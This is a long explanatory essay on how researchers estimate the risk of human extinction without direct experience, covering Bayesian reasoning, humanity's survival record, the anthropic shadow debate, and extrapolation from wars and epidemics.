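# Learning about human extinction without experience of it: simulations, exercises and thought experiments as evidence

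## Why human extinction cannot be learned about from experience

Human extinction is the death of every human being. Researchers increasingly study how likely it is and what might cause it, but they can't study it from experience. Societies learn about house fires, epidemics and plane crashes largely by suffering them and counting them, whereas extinction would leave no one to learn from it. Beliefs about extinction therefore rest on substitutes: the record of survival so far, smaller disasters, computer models, exercises in which officials play out an imagined crisis, arguments from imagined cases, and the opinions of experts. The value of these substitutes as evidence depends partly on what direct experience would have provided.

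### Extinction, existential risk and global catastrophe

Humans are certain to go extinct eventually, if only because the universe will one day be unable to support life. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) concludes that we should worry about premature extinction, which cuts off a future that people could otherwise have had. She also does not think it would be concerning in itself if humans slowly evolved into another species, although biologists would then count *Homo sapiens* as extinct.

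An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Besides extinction, it covers the risk of a collapse from which advanced civilisation never recovers, or of a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow.

A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster that humanity survives. Researchers have not agreed on how bad it has to be. A 2025 review by ÓhÉigeartaigh, *Extinction of the human species*, reports one threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage and another of a tenth of the world's population, which is about eighty times as many deaths. Many writers also count extinction as a global catastrophe, but separating the two helps with questions of evidence, because a global catastrophe leaves survivors who can record what happened.

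### Why trial and error fails

In the classic statement of the problem, *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argues that human attitudes to risk grew out of managing recurring dangers by trial and error, including dangerous animals, poisonous foods, car accidents, influenza and even world wars. With existential risks, waiting to "see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience" is unworkable, so people have to foresee the threat and pay for prevention before anything has gone wrong.

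Nuclear engineers had reached a similar point thirty years earlier. Häfele (1973), in *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges*, observed that engineers ordinarily make machines safer by watching them fail, but that nobody could accept learning reactor safety this way, because every country, and eventually the globe, is too small for it. He coined the word "hypotheticality" for the region where theory and experiment can no longer correct each other, so arguments stay inconclusive. Similarly, the physicist Alvin Weinberg (1972), in *Science and trans-science*, used the name "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that people can state in the language of science but that science cannot answer. Suppose an engineer calculates that a reactor has one chance in ten million of a catastrophic accident in any year. Weinberg noted that checking this figure directly would require running something like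 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, which would still produce only one accident on average.

Harvey Brooks, in a 1972 letter also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, complained that Weinberg had mixed questions that science can never answer with questions that it cannot answer yet. The distinction is useful for extinction too, because Bostrom's argument combines four obstacles that differ in how permanent they are and which hazards they affect.

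Our species has never gone extinct, so anyone who wants a frequency has to take it from other species. There are many cases to count, since Bostrom cites an estimate that 99% of all species that ever lived are extinct, but the resulting rates may not apply to humans. For example, ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that infectious disease contributed to 3.7% of the species extinctions known to have occurred between 1500 and 2008. Unlike other species, humans have vaccines, which protect against disease, and airlines, which spread it, so it is hard to say whether this figure is too high or too low for us. Humans also live in a wide range of environments and can respond to a threat once they understand it. ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that we have no similar extinctions to draw on.

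After human extinction, nobody would be left to observe the result. Extinction is a very clear example of an existential catastrophe, but it would not change anyone's estimates because, as Greaves remarks, the person making them would be dead. Bostrom similarly says that only a fool would bet on human extinction, because there would be no chance of collecting. People alive in 2100 will know that forecasts of extinction before that year were wrong or at least unfulfilled, but nobody will ever know that such a forecast came true. Survivors' view of the past is also skewed by observation selection effects, because people can observe only what is compatible with their own existence. The lack of any observers afterward is special to extinction. The subjects of a permanent dictatorship would still be around to observe it, though Greaves describes a version in which the regime's hold is secretly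 unbreakable and people go on rationally hoping for a recovery that cannot come.

Learning by trial and error requires both a surviving observer and a chance to try again. Every existential catastrophe rules out another try, even if people survive, because such catastrophes are permanent by definition. The subjects of a permanent dictatorship, for example, might understand perfectly well how their grandparents let it happen but have no way to use that knowledge.

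Many of the possible causes are also too new to have a record. Bostrom thinks there were probably no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century, apart from a very large comet or asteroid. Astronomers have worked out the paths of 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre across, and ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the resulting estimate of an impact in the coming century as 1 in 120,000. By contrast, there are no past releases, large or small, from which to estimate the risk from "mirror bacteria", hypothetical synthetic organisms whose molecules have the opposite handedness to those of all existing life. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at making them.

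Newness is the only obstacle on this list that time can reduce, so it belongs on the "cannot answer yet" side of Brooks's line. But a dangerous technology's record accumulates only while people are exposed to its risks.

Bostrom qualifies his claim in a footnote. We have experience of milder versions of some hazards, and the impacts of smaller meteors help to quantify the probability of a species-destroying one, but he says most of the serious existential risks have no precedent. ÓhÉigeartaigh adds that few hazards look able to kill everyone on their own, and that the more plausible routes to extinction involve several at once. For example, a world devastated by nuclear war might be unable to divert an asteroid. Even if we have some record of each hazard, we have no record of such a combination.

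### No practice at this kind of learning

People faced with a new problem have usually solved similar ones, and that practice has taught them how to approach it. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson called this second layer of learning "deutero-learning", or learning to learn. Because errors are harmful, organisms form habits for dealing with whole classes of problems instead of making every mistake separately.

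Burton, in *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk*, uses Bateson to sharpen Bostrom's point. He argues that with existential risk we lack both trial-and-error learning and the learning to learn that normally grows out of it, so we have to get the benefits of practice without having practised. A weather forecaster who overrates the chance of rain finds out within days, and after some years knows which charts to trust. Nobody has had that training with extinction, so nobody has learned which kinds of evidence about it to trust. People will bring habits learned elsewhere, and Burton warns that such habits work partly because people do not examine them. He suspects that sorting catastrophes into types and attaching probabilities is one of these habits, since it draws attention away from the processes that would lead to a catastrophe. His warning is a fair one about how to use probabilities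 but a weak reason to do without them, because people who must choose between precautions have to compare dangers somehow.

### Objective chance and subjective probability

There is no series of past human extinctions from which to calculate a probability. For Bostrom, the probability can instead be subjective, meaning a degree of belief held under uncertainty. His example is the first test of an atomic bomb. Some people at the time feared that the explosion might set off a runaway reaction and ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, so the objective chance, the one fixed by the physical facts, was zero. Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk because, given what anyone knew then, there was some subjective probability of disaster.

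The people at the test site had no access to the objective chance except through their own best estimate of it, so it is hard to see what else they could have based their decision on.

A subjective probability need not be arbitrary. Greaves distinguishes two things that Bostrom's word "subjective" covers: a personal credence, which is whatever degree of belief somebody happens to hold, and an evidential probability, which is the degree of belief that a body of evidence supports. A bad day might make a person much gloomier about the future of humanity without changing the evidence. Published figures for these risks are rough attempts at evidential probability. Bostrom wrote that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and the philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put it at about one in six for the coming century. ÓhÉigeartaigh finds it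 reasonable to see some element of guesswork in Ord's figure.

Simulations and exercises can matter only as evidence. Running a computer model of an asteroid strike can change what people ought to believe about the asteroid, but it has no effect on the asteroid itself.

### How far a result should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change and is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, because there is one chance in favor for every 19 against.

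odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that a hazard could kill everyone. She runs a simulation in which everyone dies. Suppose this result would appear 80% of the time if the hazard could kill everyone and 60% of the time if it could not, perhaps because the programmer chose pessimistic assumptions throughout. The likelihood ratio is 80/60, or 4/3, so the result should raise her probability only slightly, from 5% (odds of 1 to 19) to about 6.6% (odds of 4 to 57).

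Now suppose the simulation is more discriminating and would give the same result only 10% of the time when the hazard is not real. The ratio is then 8, the odds become 8 to 19, and her belief should rise to about 30%. Out of 1,000 imagined hazards like this one, 50 are real, and 40 of those produce the dire result. With the gloomy simulation, 570 of the 950 harmless hazards also produce it, so 40 of the 610 hazards with a dire result are real. With the discriminating simulation, only 95 harmless hazards produce it, so 40 of 135 are real.

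| Chance of the dire result if the hazard is real | Chance of it if the hazard is not real | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the dire result (from 5%) | Belief if the result does not appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 6.6% | 2.6% |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 30% | 1.2% |

The first column is the same in every row, so all the difference comes from the second, which shows how often the method would raise the alarm when there is no danger. People tend to forget this number when a result is vivid. The last column also matters, because an alarming result gives little reason for alarm if the method could hardly have given a reassuring one.

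When the rule is applied to extinction, both percentages in the ratio are judgements, often loose ones, because there are no known cases to test a method on. A doctor, by contrast, can learn how often a blood test goes wrong by trying it on patients whose condition she already knows. Repeated results also need to be independent to count in full. Two independent results, each with a ratio of 4/3, would together raise a 5% belief to about 8.6%, but a second run of the same model on the same assumptions adds almost nothing because it is not independent of the first.

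### From the artificial setting to the real one

External validity is the degree to which a result from an artificial setting holds in the real one. Weinberg gives an example in which it cannot be assumed. To test directly whether a dose of 150 millirems of radiation raises the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent, at the usual 95% confidence level, a laboratory would need about 8 billion mice. Researchers instead give much larger doses to far fewer mice and extrapolate to the low dose. If the question is about people, they must also extrapolate from mice to people. Either extrapolation can be wrong even if the experiment is flawless.

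Making a test more realistic helps only partly. Häfele explains that reactor engineers test parts such as pressure vessels and pumps separately, and then need a theory of how the parts interact before they can conclude anything about the plant. They therefore want to test increasingly large units. But if they test the whole plant, they learn only that one device worked at one time and place, which does not support a general conclusion.

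Poor external validity moves the likelihood ratio towards 1. If a feature of the artificial setting produced a result, that result would have appeared whether or not the hazard is real. This applies to reassuring results too. If an exercise ends at a scheduled time and its rules keep everyone alive until then, their survival is no evidence that humanity would survive the real hazard.

The substitutes for experience imitate different parts of what is missing:

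- The record of survival imitates a long series of trials, all of which humanity has passed.
- Smaller disasters and near misses (events that could have become disasters and did not) imitate the catastrophe at a reduced size, or stopped partway.
- Computer models imitate the physical, biological or social process that would do the killing.
- Wargames, in which people make the decisions of opposing sides in an imagined conflict, and tabletop exercises, in which officials or experts talk their way through an unfolding crisis, imitate choices under pressure.
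- Scenarios imitate a history of the event, written beforehand. Staged tests put a real AI system into an invented situation and so imitate the occasion on which it might do harm.
- Thought experiments imitate a controlled experiment, with the controls held fixed by stipulation.
- Theoretical calculations imitate the outcome of a trial that is too dangerous or too slow to run.
- Expert judgement imitates the testimony of somebody who has been through it.

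## What humanity's survival so far shows

Anatomically modern humans have survived for at least 200,000 years, although every year carried some chance of an asteroid, eruption or disease that could have killed them all. This record seems to be evidence against a high risk of extinction, and its apparent strength is easy to calculate. It is harder to decide whether survivors are entitled to use that evidence, since nobody would have been left to record an extinction.

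### A ceiling on natural risk

Suppose that the chance of extinction is the same every year, and call this yearly rate μ. The chance of surviving for t years is then

e^(−μt)

where e is a constant of about 2.718. The chance shrinks quickly as time passes. For example, a species with a 10% chance of lasting 100,000 years has only a 1% chance of lasting 200,000. The fossil record suggests that a constant rate is a reasonable approximation for many groups of species.

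*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this formula to compare possible rates of extinction from natural causes. At a rate of 1 in 100 million a year, humanity would have had a 99.8% chance of lasting 200,000 years. At 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance would have been about one in a million. The likelihood ratio is therefore about a million to one in favour of the lower rate. Someone who initially thought the higher rate a thousand times more probable should end up thinking the lower rate a thousand times more probable.

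This method has the advantage of not needing a list of hazards. A researcher who adds up the risks from asteroids, volcanoes and so on will leave out any danger nobody has thought of, but our ancestors had to survive those dangers too.

The result is a ceiling on the rate and not an estimate of it. A rate of 1 in a million a year would have given humanity an 82% chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the record hardly distinguishes it from 1 in 100 million. The height of the ceiling depends on when the record starts and on how bad a fit one is willing to accept:

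| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly rate that fits 10 times worse than a rate near zero | Yearly rate that fits a million times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

A rate of 1 in 87,000 a year is roughly 1 in 870 per century. If the rate varied over time, the same calculation gives an upper limit on its average. That limit also holds if natural hazards have become less dangerous to us, perhaps because people are now so numerous and widespread, but it fails for hazards that have grown.

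### The objection that survivors always find a record of survival

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) challenged a similar inference from the nearly 4 billion years that life has lasted on Earth. They asked readers to imagine that something sterilises a typical region of space every 10,000 years. One possibility is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nearly every planet would soon be dead, but in a large enough universe a few would escape by luck, and only those planets would still have observers. Their inhabitants would look back on a long, calm past and might think themselves safe, although they would probably be destroyed soon.

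Observers will always find that their own planet has survived, so Tegmark and Bostrom used the date when Earth formed to estimate how often catastrophes sterilise planets. If sterilisation were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before destruction arrived. Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. By comparing this date with estimates of when habitable planets form, they ruled out an average interval between catastrophes of less than 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence, and of less than 1.1 billion years at 99.9% confidence.

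Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, extended the objection to hazards that life sometimes survives, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. They argued that people who estimate such risks from observed frequencies will systematically underestimate them, because the record omits the anthropic shadow, the set of past catastrophes that nobody would be alive to find. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) had already drawn this conclusion, illustrating it with the asteroid that struck Earth about 65 million years ago. Only an impactor within a narrow range would have caused the kind of mass extinction that led to humans appearing when they did.

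*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) reconstructs the main numerical example from *Anthropic Shadow*, which is about supervolcanoes. In each period there is a 0.5 chance of an eruption, and the inhabitants have a 0.1 chance of surviving one. If there are 1,000 inhabited planets at the start of a period, 500 have no eruption. The other 500 have one, and it kills everyone on 450 of them. That leaves 550 planets with people on them, and the people on only 50 of those, or 1 in 11, would find that an eruption had happened in that period.

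With P for the chance of an eruption and Q for the chance of surviving it, the general formula is

expected frequency in survivors' records = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

which gives 0.05/0.55, or 1/11, in this case. Over many periods, survivors would find eruptions in about one period out of 11, when the true chance is one in two. The true chance is 5.5 times the frequency they see. If every eruption were fatal, survivors would never find one at all, and for events of this sort Ćirković and colleagues thought people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

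### Thomas's reply

Thomas accepts the figure of 1/11 but thinks it is the answer to the wrong question. It is the probability that survivors will find an eruption in their past if the chance of an eruption is one in two. Real survivors do not know that chance and have to infer it from what they find in the rocks.

In the version of the example that Thomas calls Supervolcano, one person lives on Earth in each generation until life ends. Jack lives late in the sequence. He knows how deadly eruptions are, but not how likely they are. He checks the geological record and finds that a certain fraction of the generations so far were preceded by an eruption, and that none of these eruptions was fatal. Thomas claims that Jack should expect the true chance of an eruption to be close to that fraction, just as he would expect a coin's chance of heads to be close to the fraction of heads in many flips.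 Thomas argues for this by starting with the coin and changing one thing at a time.

In the Barking Dog thought experiment, a man called Jacob flips a coin of unknown bias while his dog, Gemma, watches. Each time Gemma sees heads, there is a known chance that she will bark, but she never does. If Jacob had not been counting the heads, her silence would be evidence that there were few. But he has been counting, and once the number of heads is known, the chance that Gemma stayed quiet does not depend on the coin's bias. If there were three heads, for example, that chance is Q × Q × Q, where Q is her chance of staying quiet each time she sees heads. Jacob should therefore ignore her silence and use only his count to estimate the bias.

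The next case, The Martians, replaces heads with eruptions and barks with fatal eruptions. Jill studies Earth from Mars, where there is no danger of extinction. She would have been alive to discover a fatal eruption on Earth, so her data has no anthropic shadow. Like Jacob, she knows how many eruptions there were, and she learns nothing more about how likely eruptions are from the fact that none was fatal.

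A fatal eruption would have prevented Jack, but not Jill, from existing. Suppose they share what they know, so that both know how often eruptions have happened, how many generations Earth has had so far, and that Jack and Jill exist. The only thing Jack knows that Jill doesn't is that he is Jack. Given what they share, he was as likely to be Jack as Jill whether eruptions are common or rare, so knowing that he is Jack should not change his estimate of how common they are. He can therefore trust the observed frequency if Jill can.

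### Why the two effects cancel

According to Thomas, the shadow argument neglects a base rate. Jack's survival is itself strong evidence that eruptions are rare. Given that he survived, any eruptions he finds are evidence that the chance of an eruption is higher than the observed frequency, because survivors tend to have unusually quiet histories. The shadow argument includes this upward adjustment but leaves out the downward adjustment for his survival.

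Suppose Jack's record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption, and he wants to compare a true chance of 1/2 with a true chance of 1/11. As before, life survives one eruption in ten.

| | If the chance is 1/2 | If the chance is 1/11 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 281 to 1 for 1/11 |
| Exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% | 3.9 to 1 for 1/2 |
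| Survival and exactly one eruption | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for 1/11 |
| A coin lands heads exactly once in 11 flips | 0.54% | 39% | 72 to 1 for 1/11 |

The last two rows have the same likelihood ratio. Each probability for Jack's full record is a tenth of the corresponding probability for the coin, because life also had to survive one eruption, and that factor is the same under both hypotheses. If Jack corrected his estimate from 1/11 to 1/2, he would choose the hypothesis that fits his evidence 72 times worse.

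Part of the shadow's appeal comes from an analogy with fishing. A woman whose net has six-inch holes catches only fish longer than six inches, so she learns nothing about smaller fish from her catch. Thomas changes the story so that she knows somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. The size of the holes is then evidence that there are no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either version, so that alone can't make her evidence worthless. Its value depends on whether the net has any connection with what is in the pond.

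In his other comparison, a researcher seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and learns little from finding that none has had a fatal heart attack. The researcher would have learned a lot if he had picked ten people at random in their youth and all of them had reached 100.

Humanity's survival is evidence that catastrophes are rare, because people are more likely to have survived this long if they are. Similarly, a family that has eaten mushrooms from the same wood for forty years has good evidence that the mushrooms are safe, even though none of them could have lived to describe a fatal meal.

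### The assumption about who one is

The step from the coin to Mars relies on a disputed assumption. The number of people who ever live on Earth depends on the eruptions, whereas the number of people in Jacob's world presumably doesn't depend on his coin. In some theories of self-locating evidence (evidence about who, where or when one is), this difference matters.

Suppose Jacob knows a great deal about the world, but not which person in it he is or whether it contains 10 people or 100. He has a 1 in 10 chance of being Jacob in the smaller world and a 1 in 100 chance in the larger one, so discovering that he is Jacob favours the smaller world by ten to one. If a coin flip settled the size of the world, this discovery would also change how likely he thinks it is that the coin landed heads. He can therefore match his belief to the coin's known chance before he learns who he is or after, but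 not both.

Thomas thinks people should follow known chances in normal situations, once they know who they are, and he is willing to accept whatever this implies about someone who doesn't know who he is. Otherwise, our ordinary reasoning about coins would depend on how the coins' landing affected the world's total population. One can also follow the known chances both before and after learning who one is, by treating one's own existence as evidence that there are many people. This principle, called the self-indication assumption, has the drawback of strongly favoring theories on which the universe has an enormous population, simply because they offer more chances to exist.

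If Thomas is wrong about this, the factor of 5.5 still does not apply. Jack would instead have a reason to favour hypotheses on which fewer people ever live, and therefore on which extinction comes sooner. This reasoning is a version of the doomsday argument and does not depend on eruptions missing from the geological record.

The anthropic shadow can return under two assumptions. The first is that the universe has so many inhabited planets that some observers reach our stage of history however common catastrophes are. The second is that we should think of ourselves as a random draw from those observers alone. Everyone in this group has survived, so its members can't infer from their survival how common catastrophes are, and they have only the biased record to go on. But it is hard to justify excluding observers at earlier stages. If we include them, frequent catastrophes make our own position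 surprising, because nearly all observers would live early in their planet's history. Tegmark and Bostrom use much the same reasoning when they use Earth's late formation to show that catastrophes are rare.

A reference class is the group from which a person counts as a random draw, and a recent proposal gives another reason to doubt such a narrow one. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) set out a method for problems about life in the universe. They take a reasoner's evidence to be that she exists and that she is the one selected from all the observers. They multiply the probability that she exists by the probability that she is selected if she does. They conclude that the choice of reference class makes no substantive difference as long as the class is large enough for the question. They also point out that anyone who uses only the selection step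 must already have allowed for their own existence when setting their starting probabilities. This is close to Thomas's complaint about base rates, though they don't discuss his argument.

### A defence of the shadow

Turchin and two anonymous coauthors still defend the anthropic shadow. Their toy example is a planet-sterilising explosion that has an even chance of happening in any 100 million years. Earth would then have had about one chance in 35 trillion of going 4.5 billion years without one. They do not think these odds rule out the hypothesis, because some steps in evolution, such as the origin of life, may have been just as improbable.

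This reply is weak because, if the origin of life was a fluke, it was equally improbable whether or not planets tend to explode, so it drops out of the likelihood ratio. Our survival is still trillions of times more likely if planets rarely explode than if they tend to.

Turchin and his coauthors worry about what they call anthropic fragility. If a natural catastrophe is long overdue, a small human action might set it off, and their main example is runaway global warming. They don't expect a natural catastrophe soon, since even in their worst cases Earth probably has millions of years left. New human actions may well be dangerous, because nobody has tried them before. But without the anthropic shadow, our survival gives no further reason to think that Earth is that fragile.

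Thomas has the better case, because no published defence of the anthropic shadow seems to have answered his central point that survival is evidence as well as a condition for having any evidence. The remaining defences depend either on a very particular reference class or on discounting how improbable it was that we survived.

### What the dispute changes

The dispute matters little for the overall rate of natural extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to correct for the selection effect by assuming that early humans had to pass some further step, such as language or writing, before they could study their own past. If this step could happen by chance in any year, the correction raises the ceiling on that rate by less than a factor of two, even if the step would normally take billions of years. In a world where human lineages typically die out within 1,000 years, the few that become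 observers must do so very quickly, so they would look back on about 1,000 years of survival rather than the 200,000 we see.

The correction is large only if becoming an observer takes a very long and nearly fixed time. If it always takes 195,000 years, everyone who can study the record will find that their species has survived at least that long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this model implausible because chance plays some part in almost all biological and cultural change. Artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe, so the timing does not look fixed.

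Thomas argues that even the small correction is a mistake, because it takes for granted that humans lasted long enough to become observers, and that survival is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. When all the evidence is included, the original ceiling stands. He makes the same criticism of Tegmark and Bostrom, and his calculation raises their lower bound on the average time between catastrophes from 2.5 to 4.5 billion years at the 95% level.

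Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also checked the ceiling against data on other species, which they consider less exposed to the selection effect. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The highest extinction rate they cite for mammals is about 1 in 560,000 a year. These figures are consistent with the ceiling. The largest eruption of the past 2 million years, 74,000 years ago, allows a similar check. If it had nearly wiped us out, we might expect signs of a population crash among other great apes, but most show none.

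The anthropic shadow would matter more for estimates of particular hazards based on craters or volcanic deposits, where its supporters would multiply the observed frequency by a factor such as 5.5. If Thomas is right, geologists can use the observed frequencies without this correction, though they still have to deal with missing deposits and uncertain dates.

### Short records and new dangers

Survival is strong evidence about natural hazards because the record is so long. The record for nuclear weapons runs only from 1945 to 2026. If the chance of a nuclear war that killed everyone had been 1% in each of those 81 years, humanity would have had a 44% chance of surviving to the present. If it had been 0.1%, the chance would have been 92%. The likelihood ratio is only about two, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely in 1945 should now give the lower one a probability of about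 68%.

Humanity's eight decades of survival since 1945 are strong evidence against a yearly extinction risk of 10%, which would have left a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting this far. They are almost useless for distinguishing between very low risks, since they favour a yearly risk of 0.01% over one of 0.1% by a ratio of only 1.08. Humanity would have to survive until about 2276 for the record to favour 0.1% over 1% by 20 to 1. If the true risk were 1%, the chance of surviving from 1945 until then would be under 4%.

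The anthropic shadow hardly matters here either, because even if survivors could learn nothing from having survived, the likelihood ratio between annual risks of 1% and 0.1% would only fall from two to one. A bigger limitation is that the calculation treats every year alike, although arsenals and relations between states have changed greatly. It also counts a year with a nuclear close call the same as a year without one.

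Human activity has made some natural hazards more dangerous, but the long record still gives partial guidance about them. Modern travel, for instance, can spread a disease that would once have stayed in one region. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that anyone who puts the yearly chance of extinction from a natural disease above 1 in 1,000 must also believe that modern conditions have multiplied the natural risk at least 14 times, or 870 times under their tightest ceiling. The claim could still be true, but its supporters have to explain an increase that large.

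Humanity's survival for 200,000 years is no evidence about the danger of a technology that nobody has built yet, such as mirror bacteria. The chance of having survived it so far is 100% however dangerous it will be, so the likelihood ratio between any two extinction rates is exactly one.

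## What smaller disasters and near misses show

Humanity has survived wars and epidemics that killed millions of people, as well as crises that could have ended in nuclear war. Researchers try to learn about larger catastrophes by extrapolating from past disasters or studying near misses.

### Learning from one case or none

Organisations often need to learn about events they have rarely experienced. An airline has few fatal crashes to study, and an army may go decades without a battle. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes how organisations learn more from so few events.

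One way to learn from a rare disaster is to examine it in detail. A plane crash is one event, but it involves many decisions by pilots, mechanics and controllers, and investigators can learn something from each. Organisations can also study near misses, which are far more common than accidents and can reveal the same faults. A third method is to change a detail of a real event and work out what would have followed. All three methods treat the actual outcome as only one of several that the same circumstances could have produced.

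March and colleagues warn that such methods do not guarantee that people will agree about what happened, that the agreed account will be correct, or that the organisation will perform better or even survive. A detailed investigation can establish how one crash happened without showing how often the same fault causes crashes. People also tend to pick cases that stand out, and March and colleagues note that an event can seem critical partly because it makes a powerful metaphor. Invented histories are easy to shape to fit a conclusion that somebody already holds.

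Near misses are ambiguous. When two aircraft almost collide, a safety officer can conclude that collisions are a real danger or that crews are good at avoiding them. Counts of near misses also depend on people reporting them. In interviews for *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital*, most of the nurses said they never reported near misses to their group.

### Extrapolating from small wars to large ones

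Smaller disasters are numerous enough to support a more mathematical approach. Researchers fit a curve to the sizes of past events and extend it to sizes that nobody has seen. The curve is often a power law, for which

chance that an event is larger than x = (m / x)^a

where m is the size at which the curve starts and a is the tail exponent. If a is 1, events twice as large are half as common, however large they were to begin with. Human heights do not behave like this. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, applied a power law to wars, and in a later chapter, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), he imagines Americans' heights following one too, with the same average as now. One American would be as tall as the Empire State Building and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall.

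Clauset used a list of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, with battle deaths ranging from 1,000 to the 16.6 million of the Second World War. A power law with a tail exponent of about 0.53 fits the 51 wars that had at least 7,061 battle deaths. (Clauset reports 1.53, which is the exponent for the frequency of wars of each exact size. The exponent for wars above a given size is one lower.) A new war began every 1.91 years on average. If both patterns continue, Clauset calculates a 43% chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War in any 100 years.

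The small number of large wars since 1945 could be due to chance, according to simulations by Clauset, although many people think it means the pattern has changed. He defined a large war as one with more than 26,625 battle deaths. Ten began between 1914 and 1939, but only five between 1940 and 2003. He simulated many histories in which the chance of a large war never changed, and about 62% of them contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one since 1940. By his calculation, this relative peace would have to last roughly another century before anyone could tell from the numbers alone that the pattern had changed. Statisticians at the University of Oslo reached partly different conclusions from the same data.

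The curve can also be extended beyond any war on record. In an interview for Nautilus' *Here's Why Our Postwar "Long Peace" Is Fragile*, Clauset gave a median wait of 1,339 years for a war with a billion battle deaths. Such a war would be 60 times as deadly as the Second World War, but a tail exponent of 0.53 makes it only about nine times as rare. Clauset said that nobody should use the 1,339-year figure as a prediction, and he regards it as a test of how far the pattern can be extended. The pattern fails for the distant past, since humanity has been fighting for far longer than 1,339 years without a war of that size, and the world had fewer than a billion people until about 1800.

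### Epidemics

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) similarly analysed 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They measured intensity as deaths per year divided by the world's population, which gives 5.7 deaths per thousand people a year for the Spanish flu of 1918–1920. Deaths were recorded for only 182 of the epidemics. The tail exponent was 0.71 and changed little when the team randomly altered each recorded intensity by up to 50%.

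Unlike Clauset, they allowed the frequency of epidemics to vary, because the number of new ones per year changed ninefold over the period. They estimate that an epidemic as intense as the Spanish flu would occur about once in 91 years at the rate of outbreaks around 1918, but once in 400 years at the rate seen between 2000 and 2019. If environmental change tripled the rate at which new diseases emerge, the interval would fall from 400 years to 127.

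The team left out every epidemic that ended because of a vaccine or an effective treatment, and all epidemics after 1945. The curve therefore describes epidemics that medicine did not stop. These exclusions make the data more consistent, but the estimates for today combine recent outbreak rates with death rates from before modern medicine.

In an earlier conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extended the curve to pandemics that kill most of the world's population. They estimated that one would now occur at least once every 12,000 years on average, even if a vaccine became available within a year. If every such pandemic had caused extinction, and they had always been this frequent, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would have been about 1 in 17 million. So either pandemics this deadly are rarer than the fitted curve predicts, or they usually leave survivors, or modern conditions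 have made them much more frequent.

### How much depends on the curve

A small difference in the exponent greatly changes the result of a long extrapolation, such as using the frequency of disasters of one size to estimate how often disasters 1,000 times as large occur.

| Tail exponent | Share of disasters above the smaller size that also exceed the larger |
|---|---|
| 0.53 (Clauset's wars) | 1 in 39 |
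| 0.71 (Marani and colleagues' epidemics) | 1 in 135 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1.5 | about 1 in 30,000 |

Even the uncertainty within one study can be large. If Clauset's curve continued to 8 billion battle deaths, roughly everyone alive, the chance of a war that large would be about 1.7% per century. His margin of error for the exponent is ±0.07, which puts the chance anywhere from about 0.7% to 4.5%.

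That range assumes that a power law is the right curve. González-Val (2015), in *War size distribution*, found a power law plausible for wars but could not reject a log-normal distribution, whose tail eventually falls faster. Two curves that closely fit past wars can give vastly different probabilities for a war that kills everyone. More careful statistics cannot remove this difficulty, because Mossel and Ohannessian (2019), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, proved that nobody can reliably learn the probability of unseen events from a sample without further assumptions about the distribution. Much of any estimate extrapolated from small disasters to extinction therefore depends on those assumptions.

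The assumptions are more believable when we understand why large events resemble small ones. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, studied how battle deaths change from one year of a war to the next. In any additional year of fighting, there is about a 10% chance that deaths roughly double and a 1% chance that they grow tenfold or more. Civil wars with more than about 500 deaths a year tend to become less intense, perhaps because the two sides run out of recruits or money. Anyone who extrapolated from small civil wars without knowing this would expect too many enormous ones. The study found no such tendency in wars between states, but it had only 97 year-to-year changes from 18 of those wars.

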